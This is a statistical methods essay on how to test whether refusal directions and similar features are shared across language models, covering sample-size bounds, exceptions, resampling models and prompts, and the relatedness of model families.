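Suppose a fraction p of all models share a direction. The chance that k independently chosen models all share it is pᵏ. If all k do, the one-sided 95% lower bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

lower bound = 0.05^(1/k)

| Models tested, all successful | Lower bound on the share of all models |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
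| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

Finding the direction in five out of five models is just enough to conclude that most models share it. To conclude that at least 95% do, a researcher needs to find it in 59 out of 59, or 92 out of 93.

A claim about a fixed list of existing models needs fewer tests, but it doesn't cover models released later. If a researcher draws ten models at random from a population of 20 independent models and finds the direction in all ten, they can be 95% confident that at least 17 of the 20 share it. That lower bound is 85%, compared with 74% for an unlimited population.

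These bounds treat each model's result as certain, although the test within each model can be wrong. Ince, Paton and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian inference of population prevalence*, propose testing each participant separately and then estimating how common the effect is in the population from the share who show it. *Within-participant statistics for cognitive science* notes that the method also works for neural networks, provided the test has a controlled false-positive rate within each one. If a fraction γ of models share the direction, the expected share that pass is

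share passing = γ × power + (1 − γ) × false-positive rate

With a false-positive rate of 5%, five passes out of five imply that at least 53% of models share the direction, slightly below the 55% in the table. Low power has a larger effect. If the test detects a shared direction only 80% of the time, a direction shared by every model will still fail the test in one model out of five on average. Researchers should therefore report the test's power within each model, which depends partly on how reliably they can estimate that model's direction.

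### How to count an exception

Gemma was the exception among Kim and Han's five model families, with a mean cosine similarity of only 0.19 to the other four. With a match threshold of 0.5, six of the ten pairs pass. All four failing pairs include Gemma, so the fair count is four families out of five.

When four out of five families match, the exact two-sided 95% interval for the proportion of families that share the direction is 28% to 99%. The one-sided 95% lower bound is 34%, compared with 55% if all five had matched. The result is therefore compatible with a direction that nearly every family shares and with one that most families lack.

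Kim and Han acknowledge that the shared structure isn't universal and describe Gemma as a "systematic weaker member", but they leave it out of their headline detection results. Including Gemma lowers accuracy at identifying the behaviour from 83% to 70%, and the mean AUROC from 0.95 to 0.90. They say in the abstract that the higher figures apply to the aligned cluster, but give the 83% without this qualification in the conclusion.

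Redefining the population as "Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi" after seeing the results removes the exception without adding any evidence. If only half of all families shared a direction, all five families in a study would share it 3% of the time, and at least four would share it 19% of the time. Researchers who can drop one family afterwards are therefore six times as likely to report complete agreement. If they can drop two, the chance rises to 50%.

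An exception can justify a narrower claim if researchers find a cause that they can check in other models. For example, if they suspect that a few very large coordinates in Gemma's activations distort the comparison, they could predict which untested families should fail for the same reason and test them. Gemma also aligned worst under Sudakov and colleagues' quite different maps, so the anchor method is probably not the whole explanation. In Kim and Han's study, the smaller Gemma 2 2B also stood apart from the other families, but it hardly counts as a second exception because it is related to the first.

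Whether Gemma is an exception for refusal depends on the threshold. A classifier trained on the other four families separated harmful from harmless prompts in Gemma with an AUROC of 0.80, compared with an average of 0.95 when one of those four was held out instead. On JailbreakBench, the figures were 0.68 and 0.81. Gemma would pass a threshold of 0.75 on the first dataset and fail it on the second, so researchers need to set the threshold before they see the results.

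In the test with ten behaviours, the classifier correctly assigned 87% of Gemma's harmful requests to refusal, but this is poor evidence that refusal transferred. The classifier probably labelled many prompts as refusal whatever they contained, because it correctly classified at most 7% of the prompts for eight of the other nine behaviours.

### Resampling models as well as prompts

A bootstrap that resamples only prompts gives an interval for the models already tested. To generalise to new models as well, researchers have to resample both models and prompts. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023) show in *Statistical inference on representational geometries* that simply redrawing both each time overestimates the variance because it counts the noise three times.

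They were interested in conclusions that hold for new people or animals and for new stimuli, which correspond here to new models and new prompts. Take the earlier study, in which models contribute a variance of 4, prompts 1 and noise 1:

- Resampling only models gives 4 + 1 = 5, because each model brings its noise with it.
- Resampling only prompts gives 1 + 1 = 2 for the same reason.
- Resampling both gives 4 + 1 + 3 × 1 = 8.

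The true variance is 6. Schütt and colleagues recover it by combining the three bootstrap estimates:

corrected variance = 2(V_models + V_prompts) − V_both = 2(5 + 2) − 8 = 6

This version is accurate only when there are many models and many prompts. With k models, the bootstrap also shrinks the variance between models by a factor of (k − 1)/k, which is 0.8 for five models. With five models and 200 prompts, the three bootstraps would average 4.00, 1.99 and 6.79, and the simple correction would give 5.2 instead of 6. The exact version is

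V = k/(k − 1) × V_models + n/(n − 1) × V_prompts − kn/((k − 1)(n − 1)) × (V_both − V_models − V_prompts)

and it returns 6. Studies of directions rarely include more than a dozen models, so they should use the exact version.

Schütt and colleagues also recommend using a t-test instead of reading the p-value directly from the bootstrap samples. If all five models in a study have positive scores, every resampled average is also positive, so the result looks significant at any level. The smaller factor determines the t-test's degrees of freedom. If that factor is five models, the test has four degrees of freedom, and a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors to each side instead of 1.96.

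When the score comes from pairs of models, a resample will often contain the same model twice. Researchers should leave out any pair that matches a model with itself, because the match is always perfect. Schütt and colleagues do the same with repeated stimuli.

### Repeated runs of one design

A finding about one trained model may also not hold for others trained the same way. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish an artifact (one trained model) from the procedure that produced it. To study the procedure, they trained BERT 25 times with different random seeds and measured how closely each model's choice of pronouns for 60 occupations followed the real proportions of men and women in those jobs. The correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the seed, so a researcher with one model could have found almost no gender bias or a great deal.

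Sellam and colleagues then compared two ways of reducing this bias with data in which they had swapped the pronouns. One trained the existing models further on the new data, and the other trained new models on it from the start. Starting afresh appeared to lower the bias by a further 0.06 to 0.07, but the p-value depended on what they resampled:

| Resampled | p-value |
|---|---|
| Seeds only | 0.005 |
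| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

Their method, the multi-bootstrap, resamples both factors without the correction by Schütt and colleagues. They prove that it is accurate for large samples. This is consistent with the triple-counting, because the noise term shrinks as the numbers of seeds and test items grow. With 25 seeds and 60 occupations, the method may still be somewhat conservative. A rough calculation from the published p-values suggests that the correction would lower the p-value of 0.132 to about 0.06, which is still above 0.05.

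BERT does not write answers, so the MultiBERTs cannot be used to study refusal. The Pythia runs from van der Wal and colleagues are closer to current language models. At the largest size, 410 million parameters, two of the ten runs had sudden spikes in training loss and ended with unusually low accuracy. Even between ordinary runs, agreement on individual multiple-choice questions was only moderate, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

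These models are small and have had no safety training, so a study of refusal would have to add that training. Repeated runs of larger models are scarce. Van der Wal and colleagues mention a set of ten 7-billion-parameter models with the Llama 2 design, but its developers had not released it. The Pythia seeds also changed both the initial weights and the order of the data, so researchers cannot tell from these runs which of the two caused a difference.

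### Models have relatives

Biologists had a similar problem when they treated species as independent data points. *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method* (Felsenstein, 1985) gives the example of a study of whether brain size rises with body size across eight species. If the species are really four pairs of close relatives, they provide little more information than four species would. A regression that assumes independence uses six degrees of freedom, but the true number is closer to two.

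In a more extreme example, 40 species descend from two ancestors, 20 from each. The two groups differ in both brain and body size, so an ordinary regression shows a significant relationship, although there is none within either group. Felsenstein calculates that the data contain "more nearly 3 than 40" independent points.

Choosing models at random does not solve the problem of relatedness, just as choosing species at random does not help when they all come from the same two groups. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and found large family trees of fine-tuned models whose members tended to resemble each other. A random sample from Hugging Face would contain many descendants of a few popular base models.

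Felsenstein allows one exception, for traits that adapt to the current environment so quickly that ancestry has no remaining effect on them. Refusal directions would fall under this exception if safety training created them from scratch each time. Tsatsos's results make this unlikely for harm probes, because further training rotated their directions only moderately.

Biologists account for shared ancestry by comparing close relatives with each other. The difference between two sister species depends only on what happened after they separated, so it is independent of the difference between another pair of sisters. Eight species yield seven independent contrasts. This method would suit a claim such as "larger models have more closely matching refusal directions", which a researcher could test within each model family. It does not help establish how common a direction is, because subtracting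 one relative from another removes whatever they share.

For that purpose, the usual tool is the design effect from survey statistics. If each family contributes m models and the outcomes within a family have a correlation of ρ, then

effective number of models = total number / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Twelve models in four families of three, with ρ = 0.8, count as about 4.6 independent models (12/2.6). If all 12 shared the direction, the lower bound on the share of models that have it would be about 52%, compared with 78% for 12 independent models.

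Adding more models from the same four families barely raises the effective number. With ten models from each family, it is 4.9, and it can never exceed 4/0.8, or 5. Twelve models from 12 unrelated families would have an effective number of 12.

Kim and Han extended their comparison to 11 models and found the same clusters of behaviours. This is useful evidence that the result holds across model sizes, but all 11 came from the original five families. If the correlation between models in the same family is again 0.8, the 11 models would provide about as much evidence as five independent ones.

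Linguists have the same problem, because related languages aren't independent samples. Many choose a balanced sample, such as one language per family. *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (Macklin-Cordes, 2022) argues that this discards most of the data and still doesn't make the languages independent, and recommends using the whole family tree. For models, a reasonable compromise is to analyse all of them but base the uncertainty estimate on the number of families.

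*Repetition, Not Length* (2026), a study of text-to-speech models, accounts well for related models. All six of its models made large errors when they had to repeat a word a certain number of times, but they came from only three families. Its most cautious analysis gave a one-in-25 chance that a fourth family would not show the problem at all. Standard corrections for clustering can also fail with so few families. *GYROval* (2026), which treats models as the clusters, reports that tests meant to have a 5% false positive rate have a rate of 8% to 12% with panels of 11 to 20 models.

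### Finding out who is related

Developers do not always say where a model's weights came from. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, cite an earlier finding that more than 60% of models on Hugging Face have no parent listed. Models with different names and architectures can also be related. For example, *Independence Tests for Language Models* found that StripedHyena-7B shares layers with Mistral-7B. A refusal direction found in both could be mistaken for evidence that architecture doesn't matter, even though part of one model came from the other.

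The same study traced the layers of Llama 3.2 1B and 3B to specific layers of Llama 3.1-8B. All three are among Kim and Han's 11 models, so the correlation within the Llama family may well be higher than 0.8.

Researchers can now detect copied weights fairly reliably. Bin Adil and Aamir compared 15 models with eight possible parents and identified the parent of all 13 models that came from one of the eight, with no false matches. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) used the weights of more than 110 pairs of models to distinguish pairs with a common base, pairs from the same series and unrelated pairs.

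Distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, is harder to detect because it copies no weights. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) deliberately groups distilled models with independent ones because its method is meant to trace weights. That is the right choice for a licence dispute, but a student model could still acquire its teacher's way of representing harm. A study of shared directions should therefore treat a teacher and its student as related unless there is evidence that they are not.

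Models' outputs can reveal relationships that their weights do not. *PhyloLM* (2024) builds family trees by comparing the tokens that models generate to continue a text. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) uses the probabilities that models assign to given answers, so it also works for models whose weights are private. However, two models can have similar outputs only because they were trained on similar text.

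### Similar mistakes across developers

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. Sharing a developer raised the rate by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by about 8. More accurate models agreed more often, even after accounting for these factors.

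*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting, where the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77. By the design-effect formula, averaging the three models' forecasts reduces error only as much as averaging about 1.2 independent forecasts.

A study of directions has to estimate ρ from the variation in its match scores, within and between families, rather than from these correlations. The correlations measure whether models fail on the same questions, and some questions may have a wrong answer that any model would be likely to give.

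They do suggest that no two large language models are fully independent, probably because most learned from much the same web text. This matters less if the claim covers only models trained on such text, because they all share this influence and a sample of them can still represent the group. But the sample can't show whether a model trained on very different data would have the same direction, or whether the direction comes from the text or from how neural networks learn.

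### A sampling plan

Released models from different developers usually differ in architecture, data and safety training all at once. When one fails to match, as Gemma did, the comparison cannot show which of these is responsible. The solution is to train small models in every combination of the factors of interest. Three architectures, three datasets and three seeds would require 27 runs, all with the same safety training. Researchers could then compare pairs that differ in known ways:

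| What the two models share | What differs | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and data | Seed | The best match to expect from repeated training |
| Architecture | Data and seed | The effect of data, beyond that of the seed |
| Data | Architecture and seed | The effect of architecture, beyond that of the seed |
| Only the safety training | Architecture, data and seed | Whether the match survives all the changes together |

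Chang and colleagues' models already cover part of this design, with many data recipes and three pretraining seeds for each. Training state-space models on five of those recipes, with three seeds each, would add architecture as a factor and require 15 new runs.

The best way to divide the runs depends on the claim. Three architectures are only three observations about architectures in general, however many seeds each has, and three successes give a lower bound of 37%. A claim that architecture does not matter would be better tested on nine architectures, each with three datasets and one seed. This would also take 27 runs, and would raise the bound to 72% if all nine succeed. Measuring the effect of the seed would then require separate repeated runs.

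Small models trained for an experiment may differ from the ones people use, so a second stage should test released models:

1. Define the population, the success threshold and the rule for deciding which models are related.
2. List the separate families, checking weights where possible and treating known distillation as a relationship.
3. Choose one model at random from each of at least ten families, and add relatives from a few of them to estimate ρ.
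4. Develop the method on some additional families, then freeze it before testing the ten.
5. Report the result for every model, and count an exception against the original population.

Ten successes would support a claim about roughly three-quarters of the population. A claim about 95% of the population may not be possible yet, because it would require testing 59 independent families of open models, and there may not be that many. Bin Adil and Aamir's reference database contains only 37 base models, several of which are related.
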